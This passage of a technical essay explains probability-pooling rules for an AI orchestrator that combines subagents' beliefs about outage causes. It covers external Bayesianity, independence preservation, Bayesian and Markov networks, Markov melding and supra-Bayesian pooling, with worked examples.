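The logarithmic pool fails marginalization, as the outage example showed. With three or more outcomes, the only rules that satisfy both external Bayesianity and marginalization copy one agent's probabilities.

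The proof starts from the earlier result that marginalization leaves only weighted averages, possibly mixed with a fixed distribution such as past frequencies. External Bayesianity rules out the mixture, so the fixed distribution must have a weight of zero. For example, suppose that past frequencies of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), where the first number is for a leak, have a weight of 0.2, and that a new finding proves the cause is a leak. If the orchestrator merges first and then updates, its probability of a leak is 1. If the agents update first, they all report 1, but the merged probability is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96.

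That leaves ordinary averages. Merging before the update shifts weight toward the agents that had expected the finding, while merging afterwards keeps the original weights. Whenever two agents have positive weight, some reports will give different results under the two orders, as with A and B above, so the orders agree for all possible reports only if one agent has all the weight.

Genest published this result in 1984 as *A Conflict between Two Axioms for Combining Subjective Distributions*. Both axioms are appealing, but together they lead to a consensus that ignores all but one of the opinions, and he considered such a consensus generally unacceptable.

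The clash doesn't arise for a single yes-or-no question, because with only two outcomes there is nothing to group. An orchestrator that only asks "leak or not" can use the logarithmic pool and keep both properties.

The theorem also assumes that the merged distribution depends only on the agents' current reports, so it doesn't apply to an orchestrator that also uses stored information. The orchestrator could treat A and B as rival models, like the two readings of the timestamp, and store a weight for each. When the log entry arrives, the orchestrator changes the weights from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4. Averaging the updated reports with these weights gives 0.667, the same result as merging the reports before updating. To change the weights, the orchestrator needs to know how probable each agent considered the finding before it arrived. It can work this out if the agents had assigned probabilities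 to the causes that the entry excludes, but this is harder for a finding that no one had thought of.

If the agents aren't rival models, marginalization is usually the easier property to give up. An orchestrator can choose its list of causes before it queries the agents and keep to it, but it has little control over when evidence arrives.

### Who has seen the evidence

External Bayesianity concerns findings that every agent sees. Dietrich and List argue that it is no longer compelling when the agents hold private evidence. If two agents make separate observations that happen to have the same likelihoods L, the group has two pieces of evidence and should update on L × L, but external Bayesianity would require it to update on L only once.

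Dietrich's theory of Bayesian groups covers these cases together. He classifies new information by who learns it (everyone, exactly one agent, or any subgroup) and by whether it corresponds to an event on the group's list of outcomes. "The cause is not an API change" corresponds to such an event because it removes one of the three causes. Agent A's finding of frozen threads does not, because the list contains only causes, so the group has to represent that finding by its likelihoods. These distinctions give six kinds of group Bayesianism, each of which requires the merged distribution to change by Bayes' rule when the corresponding kind of information comes in.

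With the logarithmic pool, it hardly matters which subagents have seen information that rules out an outcome. Suppose only A has read the entry that rules out the API change. A reports (0.556, 0.444, 0) and B still reports (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The logarithmic pool gives the leak 0.714, the same as if both had read the entry, because A's zero is enough to remove the API change. The linear pool still gives the API change 0.2.

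This changes when the evidence only makes a cause less likely. For example, a weaker entry might be four times less likely under an API change than under the other causes. The table shows the merged probability of a leak in this case, using a uniform prior for the multiplicative pool.

| Who has read the weaker entry | Logarithmic pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 0.556 | 0.758 |
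| Only agent A | 0.625 | 0.833 |
| Both agents | 0.667 | 0.855 |
| No one, but the orchestrator updates the merged distribution | 0.667 | 0.833 |

The logarithmic pool matches the last row when both agents have read the entry. If only A has read it, the pool takes the square root of the likelihoods, so the entry counts for too little. The multiplicative pool is right when only A has read the entry, but counts it twice when both have.

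Dietrich proves that no rule handles both private and shared information correctly. If A learns a finding and B learns the same finding later, a rule that handles private information correctly must update the merged distribution twice. But once both have learned it, the result should be the same as if they had learned it together, and a rule that handles shared information correctly updates only once. The conflict doesn't arise for information that only rules out outcomes, because removing an outcome twice has the same effect as removing it once.

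His theorems allow the following rules, where "geometric" means a rescaled product of powers of the reports. Except for the impossibility theorem, they also assume that the rule returns a uniform distribution when every report is uniform. Of these theorems, all but the one for the multiplicative case also require continuity.

| Information | Any subgroup may learn it | Everyone learns it | One agent learns it |
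|---|---|---|---|
| Always corresponds to an event on the list | Geometric, all weights positive | Geometric, at least one weight positive | Geometric, all weights positive |
| May not correspond to an event on the list | No rule | Geometric, weights sum to 1 | Multiplicative |

Averaging doesn't appear in the table. Dietrich calls its failure to update by Bayes' rule "a death penalty", at least for those who accept the Bayesian framework.

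An orchestrator could try to stay in the first row by adding every possible finding to its list of outcomes. This fits Dietrich's reading of the impossibility, which he traces to the group having no probabilities for the things it might learn. But each yes-or-no finding doubles the list. With three causes and ten possible findings, every subagent would have to give probabilities for 3,072 combinations.

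It seems more practical to keep track of who has seen what. If the orchestrator sends each new log entry to every subagent, the logarithmic pool suits that evidence. Subagents that investigate on their own and return only a summary are in the last column of the table. Many systems will have both kinds of evidence. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (Goudie, Presanis and colleagues, 2018) shows one way to separate them. Markov melding combines statistical models that share an unknown quantity, such as the number of intensive-care admissions in a flu pandemic. It pools only the models' priors for this quantity, with a linear or logarithmic pool. Each model's own data then enters once, through its likelihood. An orchestrator could do the same if its subagents reported their priors and the strength of their evidence separately.

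Subagents may also disagree about the stakes, such as how much harm an unnecessary restart would do. Dietrich shows in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that a group whose preferences follow expected utility and change by Bayes' rule must, given two mild further conditions, combine its members' values linearly and their beliefs geometrically. So averaging may be right for the subagents' values even where it is wrong for their probabilities.

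### One zero is a veto

The property of the logarithmic pool that let A correctly rule out the API change also lets a mistaken agent rule out the true cause, however small that agent's weight and however confident the others are.

Dietrich defends this for rational groups, in which an agent who is certain presumably has decisive evidence. That presumption is doubtful for language models, since a subagent may have misread a timestamp or rounded a small number down to 0%.

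A very small probability can do almost as much damage. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted subagents give a leak 0.9, and the tenth disagrees:

| Tenth subagent's probability of a leak | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 1 in a million | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

The two pools agree closely in the first row, so the danger comes only from extreme reports. But few subagents could have evidence to distinguish one in a million from one in a trillion.

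Engineers who track moving objects with several sensors face a similar choice. Koliander and colleagues report that the logarithmic pool is more sensitive to missed detections, where one sensor fails to register an object that is there, while the linear pool is more sensitive to false alarms. They also describe Hölder pools, a family of rules between the two. If A gives a leak a probability of 0.5 and B gives it 0, a rule from this family would still give the leak some probability. But the merged value for each outcome depends only on the reports for that outcome, so by the theorem above, these rules can't be externally Bayesian.

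The logarithmic pool is undefined when every outcome gets probability zero from at least one agent, as when one agent is certain of a leak and another is certain of a race condition. Dietrich proves that if a rule must accept every possible set of reports, including these, only dictatorial rules are externally Bayesian in his sense. Adding a special definition for these cases therefore does not solve the problem. If the shared information always removes outcomes, the rule may also raise the dictator's probabilities to some power and rescale them. Under the same requirement, no rule satisfies any of the other four kinds of group Bayesianism.

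One repair is to raise any probability below, say, 0.01 to 0.01 once, in the first reports, and then apply all shared evidence to the adjusted distributions. A cause then disappears only when the orchestrator itself accepts that the evidence excludes it. If the orchestrator raises small probabilities after every update, it will bring back causes that shared evidence has ruled out.

### When every agent gains from the merger

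Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare the same pools from the agents' point of view. They treat an agent's distribution as a description of what it favors as well as what it expects. An outcome is worth the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives it, so likely outcomes score higher than unlikely ones. An agent gains from a merger if its expected score is higher under the merged distribution than under its own:

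gain of agent i = E_merged[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

Here E is the expected value under the distribution in the subscript, and all reports are positive.

They prove that under a linear pool, no agent can gain without another losing. The weighted sum of the gains is always negative unless the agents agree. The same holds for the logarithmic pool when there are only two outcomes. Suppose one agent gives a leak a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.8. Both would score higher if the merged probability rose, but it must lie between their reports, so the agent that reported 0.8 loses.

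With three or more outcomes, every agent can gain from a logarithmic pool. Suppose A reports (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) and B reports (0.9, 0.02, 0.08). The pool gives (0.918, 0.041, 0.041), and each agent's expected score rises from −0.375 to −0.360. Both gain because the pool moves probability from the causes they disagree about to the most likely cause, on which they agree. Under the linear pool, both scores would fall to −0.417. In the original outage example, where the agents gave a leak only 0.5, both lose even under the logarithmic pool. Lee and colleagues show that for some groups, no choice of positive weights makes every agent better off.

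These gains have nothing to do with accuracy. If the cause in the last example is actually a race condition, the pool has moved the agents' shared opinion further in the wrong direction, yet both still count as having gained. The theorems are therefore no argument for using the logarithmic pool in an orchestrator whose only task is to find the fault. They matter more if subagents have their own goals and might refuse to cooperate, or if the question is whether a single model can be understood as a stable coalition of parts, which Lee and colleagues set out to study.

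One of their results does help with ordinary orchestration. If a subagent is itself an orchestrator that pools its own team logarithmically, the final distribution is the same as if the top orchestrator had pooled everyone at once, provided the team's weights add up to the weight of the subagent they replace. A system can therefore add layers without changing its answer. However, a subagent can gain from the merger while a member of its team loses.

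## Independence preservation and the structure of a merged world model

An orchestrator may need to know how several faults are related as well as how probable each one is. Suppose the same contractor wrote two modules of a program, and the orchestrator asks whether each contains a serious bug. Write X for a bug in the first module and Y for a bug in the second. Agent A has a low opinion of the contractor and gives X and Y a probability of 0.8 each. Agent B has a high opinion and gives them 0.2 each. Both hold that X and Y are independent, so learning about one module would not change their view of the other. Each agent can therefore multiply its probabilities to get a full joint distribution:

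| | Both have bugs | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Agent B | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average gives each module a 0.5 probability of having a bug. If the bugs were still independent, the probability of bugs in both modules would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the average gives 0.34. A bug in the first module now raises the probability of one in the second from 0.5 to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, although both agents treat the bugs as independent. The logarithmic pool gives a probability of 0.25 for bugs in both modules, so the bugs stay independent.

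With two agents, the average misses independence by

w(1 − w) × [A(X) − B(X)] × [A(Y) − B(Y)]

which here is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. The gap closes only if one agent has all the weight or the agents agree about X or about Y, a result that Elkin and Pettigrew trace to work from 1977 and 1983. With more agents, the gap is the weighted covariance of their opinions. It is zero if the agents who give X a high probability don't tend to give Y a high one too. The basic observation is much older. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, David Pennock and Michael Wellman credit it to Yule in 1903.

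### From Laddaga's objection to the impossibility theorem

Robert Laddaga used this effect in 1977 to attack Keith Lehrer's proposal that groups should average their probabilities. He argued that "prior theoretical concerns usually determine which events are considered independent", so merging probabilities should not overturn independence judgments that everyone had settled in advance.

The conditions of McConway's theorem allow only weighted averages. *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue* (Lehrer and Wagner, 1983) proves that, under essentially the same conditions, a rule that also preserves every independence must be dictatorial.

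To prove this, they give one agent the weight w and the report (0, 1/2, 1/2), and all the others the report (1/2, 1/2, 0). Consider the events "outcome 1 or 2" and "outcome 2 or 3". Each agent is certain of one of them, and a certain event is independent of everything. The average gives the two events 1 − w/2 and 1/2 + w/2, and it gives 1/2 to both occurring together. Independence therefore requires

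(1 − w/2) × (1/2 + w/2) = 1/2

and the only solutions are w = 0 and w = 1.

Lehrer and Wagner concluded that we should drop the requirement that merging preserve independence, because in many problems nobody has any reason to care about it. In their horse-race example, one bettor gives four horses the probabilities 4/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9, while another gives them 1/9, 2/9, 4/9 and 2/9. For both bettors, "horse 1 or 2 wins" is independent of "horse 2 or 3 wins", since 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Averaging their probabilities destroys this independence, but it was an accident of the numbers that reflected no theory about horses, and the bettors probably never noticed it.

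They concede in a note that independence can matter in advance when people judge repeated trials, and that averaging may then produce "puzzling anomalies". The two modules are more like repeated trials than a horse race, so this defense of averaging doesn't settle the orchestrator's problem.

The theorem also left the logarithmic pool untouched, because that pool doesn't work event by event. In 1987 Christian Genest and Wagner closed most of this gap. As Pennock and Wellman restate the result, a pooling rule must be dictatorial if it meets these conditions:

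- There are at least five possible outcomes.
- Before rescaling, the merged value for an outcome depends only on the probabilities that the agents report for that outcome. The linear and logarithmic pools meet this condition, as do most other rules that theorists have proposed.
- Whenever all the agents hold two events to be independent, the merged distribution does too.

Adding an alarm to the example creates a fifth outcome, and the logarithmic pool then fails to preserve independence. Both agents agree that the alarm sounds if either module has a bug. If neither does, A thinks the alarm still sounds with probability 0.9, and B thinks 0.1. The outcome with no bugs therefore splits in two. A gives 0.036 to no bugs with the alarm and 0.004 to no bugs without it, while B gives 0.064 and 0.576. The pool computes √(0.036 × 0.064) = 0.048 for the first and √(0.004 × 0.576) = 0.048 for the second.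 These sum to 0.096, whereas the undivided outcome had 0.16. After rescaling, each module has a bug with probability 0.556 and both do with probability 0.278, but independence would require 0.309. Finding a bug in one module now makes a bug in the other less likely, although both agents consider the bugs independent.

The proof generalizes this. Suppose the agents change how they divide "neither" between alarm and silence without changing its total. X and Y remain independent for every agent, and the other three outcomes keep the same merged values before rescaling. For X and Y to stay independent after merging, the value of "neither" must equal the value of "only the first" times that of "only the second", divided by that of "both". So the merged value of "neither" can depend only on the total each agent gives it. This leads to almost the same equation as in the proof of McConway's theorem,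 and its solutions are weighted averages, possibly with a constant added. Genest and Wagner rule out the constant, and the averages fail for the reason Laddaga gave.

With four outcomes, the logarithmic pool preserves independence. If no probability is zero, two events can be independent only if they separate the outcomes into four cells, as in the table, and "both" times "neither" equals "only the first" times "only the second". The pool takes powers and products of the reports, which keeps this equation true. With three outcomes, as Lehrer and Wagner note, two events can be independent only when one of them is certain or impossible. An orchestrator that asks which of three causes is at work, and gets no zeros, therefore can't violate independence preservation, whichever rule it uses.

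### Every pair of events, or only the named variables

Pennock and Wellman consider it excessive to preserve every independence. With seven or more yes-or-no variables, the event "3 is true and 7 is false" might be independent of the event "either 4 is true and 2 is false, or 7 is true", but a modeler would learn little from that. It seems enough to preserve independence between the variables themselves, such as the two modules and the alarm.

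This weaker requirement allows one new kind of rule, which ignores the agents and makes all outcomes equally likely. All the variables are then independent, so the rule preserves every agreed independence, but it is useless. If the rule must also return the agents' distribution whenever they all report the same one, Pennock and Wellman prove that dictatorship is again the only option, provided that the merged value for each outcome still depends only on the reports for that outcome.

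They attribute the problem to variables that are independent at first but become dependent once something else is known, as bugs in the two modules do once the alarm sounds. The alarm raises B's probability of a bug in the second module from 0.2 to 0.47. If B then learns that the first module has a bug, this explains the alarm, and the probability falls back to 0.2. The logarithmic pool does preserve independence that holds regardless of what one learns about the other variables.

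With a few exceptions, a rule that weights peers equally, works outcome by outcome and must accept all possible reports cannot preserve every independence. *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* (Wagner, 2011) shows that under looser restrictions, a natural method preserves the independence of any fixed, finite list of discrete variables. A conference version (Wagner, 2009) addresses only how to merge the reports at hand, without seeking a rule that covers every conceivable set of reports.

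An orchestrator could do something similar by merging the reports for each module separately and multiplying the results. It could then merge the agents' probabilities for the alarm under each combination of bugs. This method guarantees that the modules stay independent, but the orchestrator has to decide in advance which independences to keep.

### Whether the independence is worth keeping

Elkin and Pettigrew consider the loss of independence a more serious fault of averaging than its failure of external Bayesianity. They cite Kyburg and Pittarelli's argument that a group will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens if merging removes an independence its members agree on. This can happen if the group uses two prices for the same ticket. Suppose it sells a ticket on "both modules have bugs" for 25 cents, the price based on the agreed independence, and buys it back for 34 cents,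 the price based on the merged probability. It loses 9 cents. But an average of coherent distributions is itself coherent, so an orchestrator that takes all its prices from the merged distribution can't lose in this way.

Preserving independence also overrides other points of agreement between the agents. Both give a probability of 0.68 that the modules are alike, meaning that both have bugs or neither does. The average keeps this figure, while the logarithmic pool lowers it to 0.5. Suppose the orchestrator wants to keep all three points of agreement: the modules are independent, equally likely to have a bug, and alike with probability 0.68. If each module has a bug with probability x, then x² + (1 − x)² = 0.68, so x is either 0.8 or 0.2. These are the values A and B reported, so the orchestrator would have to copy one agent's report.

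More importantly, the correlation that averaging introduces can be correct. If either A or B is right about the contractor and the orchestrator doesn't know which, a bug in the first module is evidence for A's view. Reweighting the agents as for the log entry, a method Elkin and Pettigrew credit to Howard Raiffa, raises A's weight from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability of a bug in the second module then becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, as the averaged distribution implied. Each agent considers the modules independent because it takes the contractor's quality as known. The orchestrator doesn't know the contractor's quality, so a bug in one module should raise its probability of a bug in the other.

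The difference grows with the number of modules. With five, the average gives a probability of 0.164 that all have bugs, while treating the modules as independent at 0.5 each gives 0.031. An orchestrator that used the second figure would underestimate that risk by a factor of about five.

However, this defense assumes that whoever is right about one module is right about the other. Suppose instead that the agents formed their views by reading each module's code, and that A may have read the first correctly and the second badly. Let c be the probability that the same agent is right about both. If each agent is equally likely to be right about each module, "both have bugs" should get

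0.34 × c + 0.16 × (1 − c)

This is 0.34 when c is 1, and 0.25 when being right about one module has no bearing on being right about the other. The orchestrator therefore needs to know why its subagents disagree. It should accept the correlation if they work from rival theories of the whole system, and merge each part on its own if they made unrelated judgments about separate parts.

Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, take the opposite view, that peers who all judge one thing irrelevant to another should keep that judgment when they resolve a dispute. They argue that no standard Bayesian method ensures this and propose using a set of distributions instead. The orchestrator could keep both A's distribution and B's, each of which treats the modules as independent, and give a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for a bug in each module. If it also put every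 average of the two into the set, the average that gives 0.34 would be included again. The range describes the disagreement accurately, but with a repair threshold of 0.7 it doesn't settle whether the orchestrator should make the repair.

### Merging world models drawn as networks

Independence also makes large world models manageable. A joint distribution over 30 yes-or-no variables needs more than a billion probabilities. A Bayesian network avoids this by representing only direct dependencies, each with an arrow from a "parent" variable to its "child". Every variable has a table with its probability for each combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the relevant table entries gives the probability of any complete outcome. If no variable has more than four parents, the network needs only 30 tables of at most 16 entries each.

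Subagents could report their world models in this form. When they all draw the same arrows, it would be convenient if the merged model had exactly those arrows, but by the results above, no reasonable rule that works outcome by outcome guarantees this. For example, A and B both draw a network with two arrows, one from each module to the alarm, but under either pool the merged network also needs an arrow between the modules.

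It might seem simpler to keep the arrows and merge the tables one at a time. Pennock and Wellman show that the result then depends on which way the arrows point. In their example, an arrow runs from event U to event V, and two agents fill in the tables as follows:

| | P(U) | P(V) if U occurs | P(V) if U does not occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Agent 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
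| Average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

The averaged tables give "U and V" a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If both agents reverse the arrow and recalculate their tables without changing any belief, averaging the new tables gives 0.33. Averaging their joint distributions directly gives 0.36.

The problem extends beyond averages. Pennock and Wellman prove that any rule that merges table by table and respects unanimity is dictatorial if the result must not depend on the order of the variables. The first variable in the network has a table of plain probabilities, while the last may have a table conditional on all the others. A rule that treats both tables alike must satisfy both marginalization and external Bayesianity, and only a dictatorial rule does.

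This theorem is less troubling if the arrows stand for causes. Agents who agree that a memory leak causes slow responses, and not the reverse, have no reason to reverse the arrow. The theorem assumes that the merged model depends only on the agents' joint distributions, but a causal graph also describes what would happen if someone intervened. An orchestrator that fixes the causal directions first can merge the tables consistently, though it should expect the entries to differ from those of an averaged joint distribution. In the example, the averaged table gives V a probability of 0.6 if U occurs, while the averaged joint distribution implies 0.72 because it gives more weight to the agent that expected U.

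### What the logarithmic pool preserves

Pennock and Wellman's positive result concerns Markov networks, whose links have no arrows. In such a network, a variable is independent of all the others once its neighbors' values are known. Suppose two agents agree that a database lock slows queries and that slow queries cause timeouts, with no other connection between the lock and the timeouts. Both agents' networks then link the lock to the queries and the queries to the timeouts. The logarithmic pool preserves any such shared structure, however much the agents' probabilities differ. In this example, each agent's distribution is a product of two factors, one for each link. The pool raises the distributions to powers and multiplies them, so the result is also a product of factors for the same two links.

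The alarm example is consistent with this. The modules become dependent once we know whether the alarm sounded, so the example's Markov network already has a link between them. The links therefore don't show that the modules were initially independent, and the pool has no structure there to preserve.

If the agents draw different networks, the merged one needs a link wherever at least one agent has one. An orchestrator with Bayesian networks can get there in four steps:

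1. In each network, link any two parents of the same child and drop the arrowheads.
2. Combine the links from all the networks.
3. Add further links so that no loop of four or more variables lacks a shortcut.
4. Put arrows back in an order that fits the added links.

Pennock and Wellman then compute the tables one by one, from the last variable to the first. This takes time roughly proportional to n × m² × 2^q, where n is the number of agents, m is the number of variables and q is the largest number of parents in the merged network. With 3 agents, 30 variables and 4 parents, the expression equals 43,200, whereas the variables have more than a billion joint outcomes. The links from the first three steps can raise q sharply, especially when the agents disagree about the structure, and with 20 parents the expression is nearly 3 billion.

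The linear pool usually connects every variable to every other, so there is little point in drawing its merged network. The orchestrator can instead keep the agents' networks separate, put each question to all of them and average the answers. For a conditional probability, it averages the agents' probabilities that the event and the condition both occur, then divides by the average of their probabilities for the condition. This may still be slow, because computing one table entry of the averaged model is NP-hard even when all the networks have the same arrows, so no known method is fast for every large network. With the dozen or so variables that a subagent could describe in a summary, computing either pool should not be a problem.

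Researchers have also tried to merge the graphs before the probabilities. Pennock and Wellman describe a method by Izhar Matzkevich and Bruce Abramson that moves arrows one at a time from one network into another and reverses those that would create a cycle. Reversing an arrow can require adding others, and finding the merged graph with the fewest arrows is NP-hard. Matzkevich and Abramson suggest keeping the independences that at least a chosen number of agents accept. Yann Bonduelle recommends that a decision maker identify the experts' differences, settle on a structure, and then calculate the probabilities.

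Settling the structure first seems right when subagents disagree about causes, because a pool can resolve such a dispute for the wrong reasons. In the earlier example, two agents disagreed about whether a restart works exactly when there is a memory leak. The agent that thinks it does gives zero probability to a leak without a successful restart and to a successful restart without a leak. The logarithmic pool therefore gives both outcomes zero probability too, fully adopting this view whatever that agent's positive weight and whatever the other agent reports. An orchestrator could learn more by asking both agents how a restart is supposed to help.

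### Joining models that share only some variables

So far, the agents have described the same variables. Subagents with separate tasks will more often have models that share only one or two variables. Markov melding joins such models at the variables they share.

Suppose agent C reads logs and agent D studies past restarts. Both models include a memory leak, but only C's includes frozen threads and only D's includes the success of a restart:

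| | Prior for a leak | Other variable, if there is a leak | Other variable, if there is no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 0.5 | Threads freeze: 0.8 | Threads freeze: 0.2 |
| Agent D | 0.2 | Restart works: 0.9 | Restart works: 0.3 |

The orchestrator first removes each agent's prior for a leak and keeps the conditional probabilities. It then pools the two priors. The equal-weight logarithmic pool gives √(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.316 for a leak and √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.632 for no leak, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. Finally, it puts the pooled prior back and multiplies:

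P(leak, threads, restart) = P_pool(leak) × P_C(threads | leak) × P_D(restart | leak)

The joined model can use C's evidence about threads to update the probability that a restart will work, because both depend on whether there is a leak. Neither agent could do this alone, since C has no information about restarts and D has none about threads. Before anyone looks at the logs, the probability that a restart will work is 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. If C then finds frozen threads, which are four times as likely with a leak, the odds of a leak go from 1:2 to 2:1, and the probability that a restart will work rises to 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7.

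If C and D had the same prior, there would be nothing to pool, and melding would reduce to a Markov combination, which Philip Dawid and Steffen Lauritzen introduced in 1993. A Markov combination leaves both agents' original models intact and adds fewer further assumptions than any other joint model that does so. When the priors differ, melding must change at least one of them, but it always preserves the conditional probabilities.

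How to pool the priors is a matter of judgment. In the example, averaging them makes little difference, giving the leak 0.35 and a successful restart 0.71 after the finding. If one agent is the authority on leaks, the orchestrator can use that agent's prior alone. Multiplying the priors gives 0.2 for a leak and only 0.6 for a successful restart. Goudie and colleagues find multiplication the least intuitive option because the result is often too concentrated, though it makes the computation much easier.

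An orchestrator could multiply priors unintentionally. Applied researchers often fit one model and pass an approximation of its conclusion to the next model as if it were data. Goudie and colleagues show that this amounts to approximate melding with multiplied priors. The same thing happens if C reports an 80% chance of a leak and D treats this as new evidence. The 80% already includes C's prior, so D counts that prior along with its own. In the example this leaves D's prior unchanged because C started from even odds, but if C had started from 10%, its prior would bias D against a leak before either had seen any evidence. C should instead report that its finding is four times as likely with a leak as without one.

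Melding assumes that the remaining parts of the two models are independent of each other once the shared variable is known. For example, it assumes that if there is a leak, frozen threads don't change the probability that a restart will work. But a large leak might well freeze more threads and also make a restart less effective, and the joined model would leave out this connection. The orchestrator could then split "leak" into "small leak" and "large leak" in the shared variable, if both agents can work with the distinction.

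The same condition shows where an orchestrator can safely divide a large problem among subagents. Goudie and colleagues split a model of British lapwings into a part that uses census counts and a part that uses records of marked birds. The two parts share only the birds' survival rate. With suitable priors, rejoining them gives exactly the original model. If the parts are also connected in some other way, the split loses information that melding can't restore.

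Goudie and colleagues advise against melding models that strongly conflict, because the result may be misleading. If C gave a leak a prior of 0.99 and D gave it 0.01, the equal-weight pool would return 0.5, and the joined model would not show that the priors had differed. Goudie and colleagues recommend investigating and resolving the conflict first, for example by modeling the bias in one of the sources.

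## Treating subagents' reports as evidence

An orchestrator can treat its subagents' reports as data, the way a doctor treats a test result, instead of blending them as opinions with a pooling rule. When a test comes back positive, the doctor considers how often that happens in people with the disease and in people without it. She then uses Bayes' rule to update her own view of the patient, rather than averaging the result with it.

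Suppose a subagent reports a 0.9 probability that a memory leak caused an outage, and the orchestrator's prior is 0.5. According to the orchestrator's records, the subagent reported 0.9 in 30% of past outages caused by leaks and in 10% of those with other causes. The new probability of a leak is 0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.75. This is lower than the subagent's 0.9 because the subagent has been overconfident in the past. If it had reported 0.9 equally often whatever the cause, the orchestrator would have stayed at 0.5.

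With several subagents, the orchestrator needs the probability of the whole set of reports under each cause:

P(cause | reports) ∝ P(cause) × P(reports | cause)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the orchestrator still has to rescale the results to sum to 1. This method is called supra-Bayesian pooling. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* cites Dennis Lindley's 1985 work for the term.

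Robert Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968) describes a decision maker who knows little about a question and must combine experts' distributions into one for a Bayesian analysis. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented the first theory of using experts that was fully consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed the field in *Combining Probability Distributions* and complained that nobody could say how to choose or interpret the weights in the usual pools. The Bayesian approach gives an expert's influence a definite meaning. *Learning from Experts* (2008) explains that a highly competent expert's reports depend strongly on the truth and so move the decision maker a long way, while an incompetent expert's reports leave the prior almost unchanged.

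A group of people usually has no real supra-Bayesian. *A Bayesian approach to compatibility, improvement, and pooling of quantum states* (2011) calls it "a pretty tall order" to expect the members to act as one, but describes the approach as useful because it shows when each pooling rule is correct. An orchestrator is an actual decision maker with its own prior, so it fits the theory better than a group of people does.

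### Deriving the multiplicative pool

The multiplicative pool follows from three assumptions. The agents and the orchestrator share a prior p, each agent updates correctly on its own finding, and the findings are conditionally independent given the cause. Call the findings a and b. If the orchestrator could see them, it would compute

P(c | a, b) ∝ p(c) × P(a | c) × P(b | c)

It cannot see them, but it can recover what it needs from the reports. By Bayes' rule, agent A's report is A(c) = p(c) × P(a | c) / P(a), so P(a | c) = P(a) × A(c) / p(c), and the same holds for B. P(a) and P(b) are the same for every cause, so they disappear when the orchestrator rescales. This leaves

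P(c | a, b) ∝ p(c) × [A(c) / p(c)] × [B(c) / p(c)] = A(c) × B(c) / p(c)

Dietrich stresses that the formula doesn't include the findings themselves. A finding may be too complex to describe, or the other members may lack the concepts for it, like jurors who wouldn't recognize a suspicious smile. The group accepts each member's interpretation of its finding and only needs to know how much the finding changed that member's probabilities. If the agents have different priors, the orchestrator divides each report by that agent's prior and multiplies its own prior by the resulting ratios.

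The result depends strongly on the prior. In Dietrich's figures, when two jurors each put the probability of guilt at 75%, the group's probability is 98.8% if both started at 10%, 90% if they started at 50%, and 50% if they started at 90%.

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) tested the formula on language models. Three agents had to judge whether a machine was faulty. Each saw a private sensor reading that was correct 70% of the time, and all saw the same inspection result. If the inspection is correct 75% of the time, and it and all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent should report a probability of 0.875, or odds of 7 to 1. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing twice by the inspection's own odds of 3 to 1 gives about 38 to 1, or 0.974, which is correct. With two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, this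 correction recovered the correct probability for all 32 combinations of readings.

The formula fails when findings matter only in combination. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50% whatever it sees. The two reports are useless, although the two facts together settle the question. Conditional independence fails here because, given a match, the order determines the delivery. In a harder version that added capacity and temperature requirements, pooling the reports gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that read the specifications got all 60 right. An orchestrator should therefore ask its subagents for facts rather than probabilities when the answer depends on combining what they know.

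### When everyone says 50% and the answer is 61%

Suppose leaks caused half of all past outages, and race conditions and API changes caused a quarter each. Agents A and B start from this prior of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and send the same reports as before, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The probability of a leak is now 0.5 in the prior and in both reports.

The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5 for the leak and 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.16 for each of the other causes. These sum to 0.82, so the probability of a leak is 0.5/0.82 = 0.61.

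One can check this by counting. The reports fit a world in which threads freeze in 50% of leaks, 80% of race conditions and 20% of API changes, while service slows down steadily in 50%, 20% and 80% of them. Out of 1,000 outages:

| Cause | Outages | Threads freeze | Threads freeze and service slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Race condition | 250 | 200 | 40 |
| API change | 250 | 50 | 40 |
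| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 205 |

Of the 205 outages with both findings, 125 (61%) are leaks. Each finding alone leaves the probability of a leak at 0.5, because A's only moves probability from the API change to the race condition and B's does the reverse. But a leak fits the two findings together better than either alternative does.

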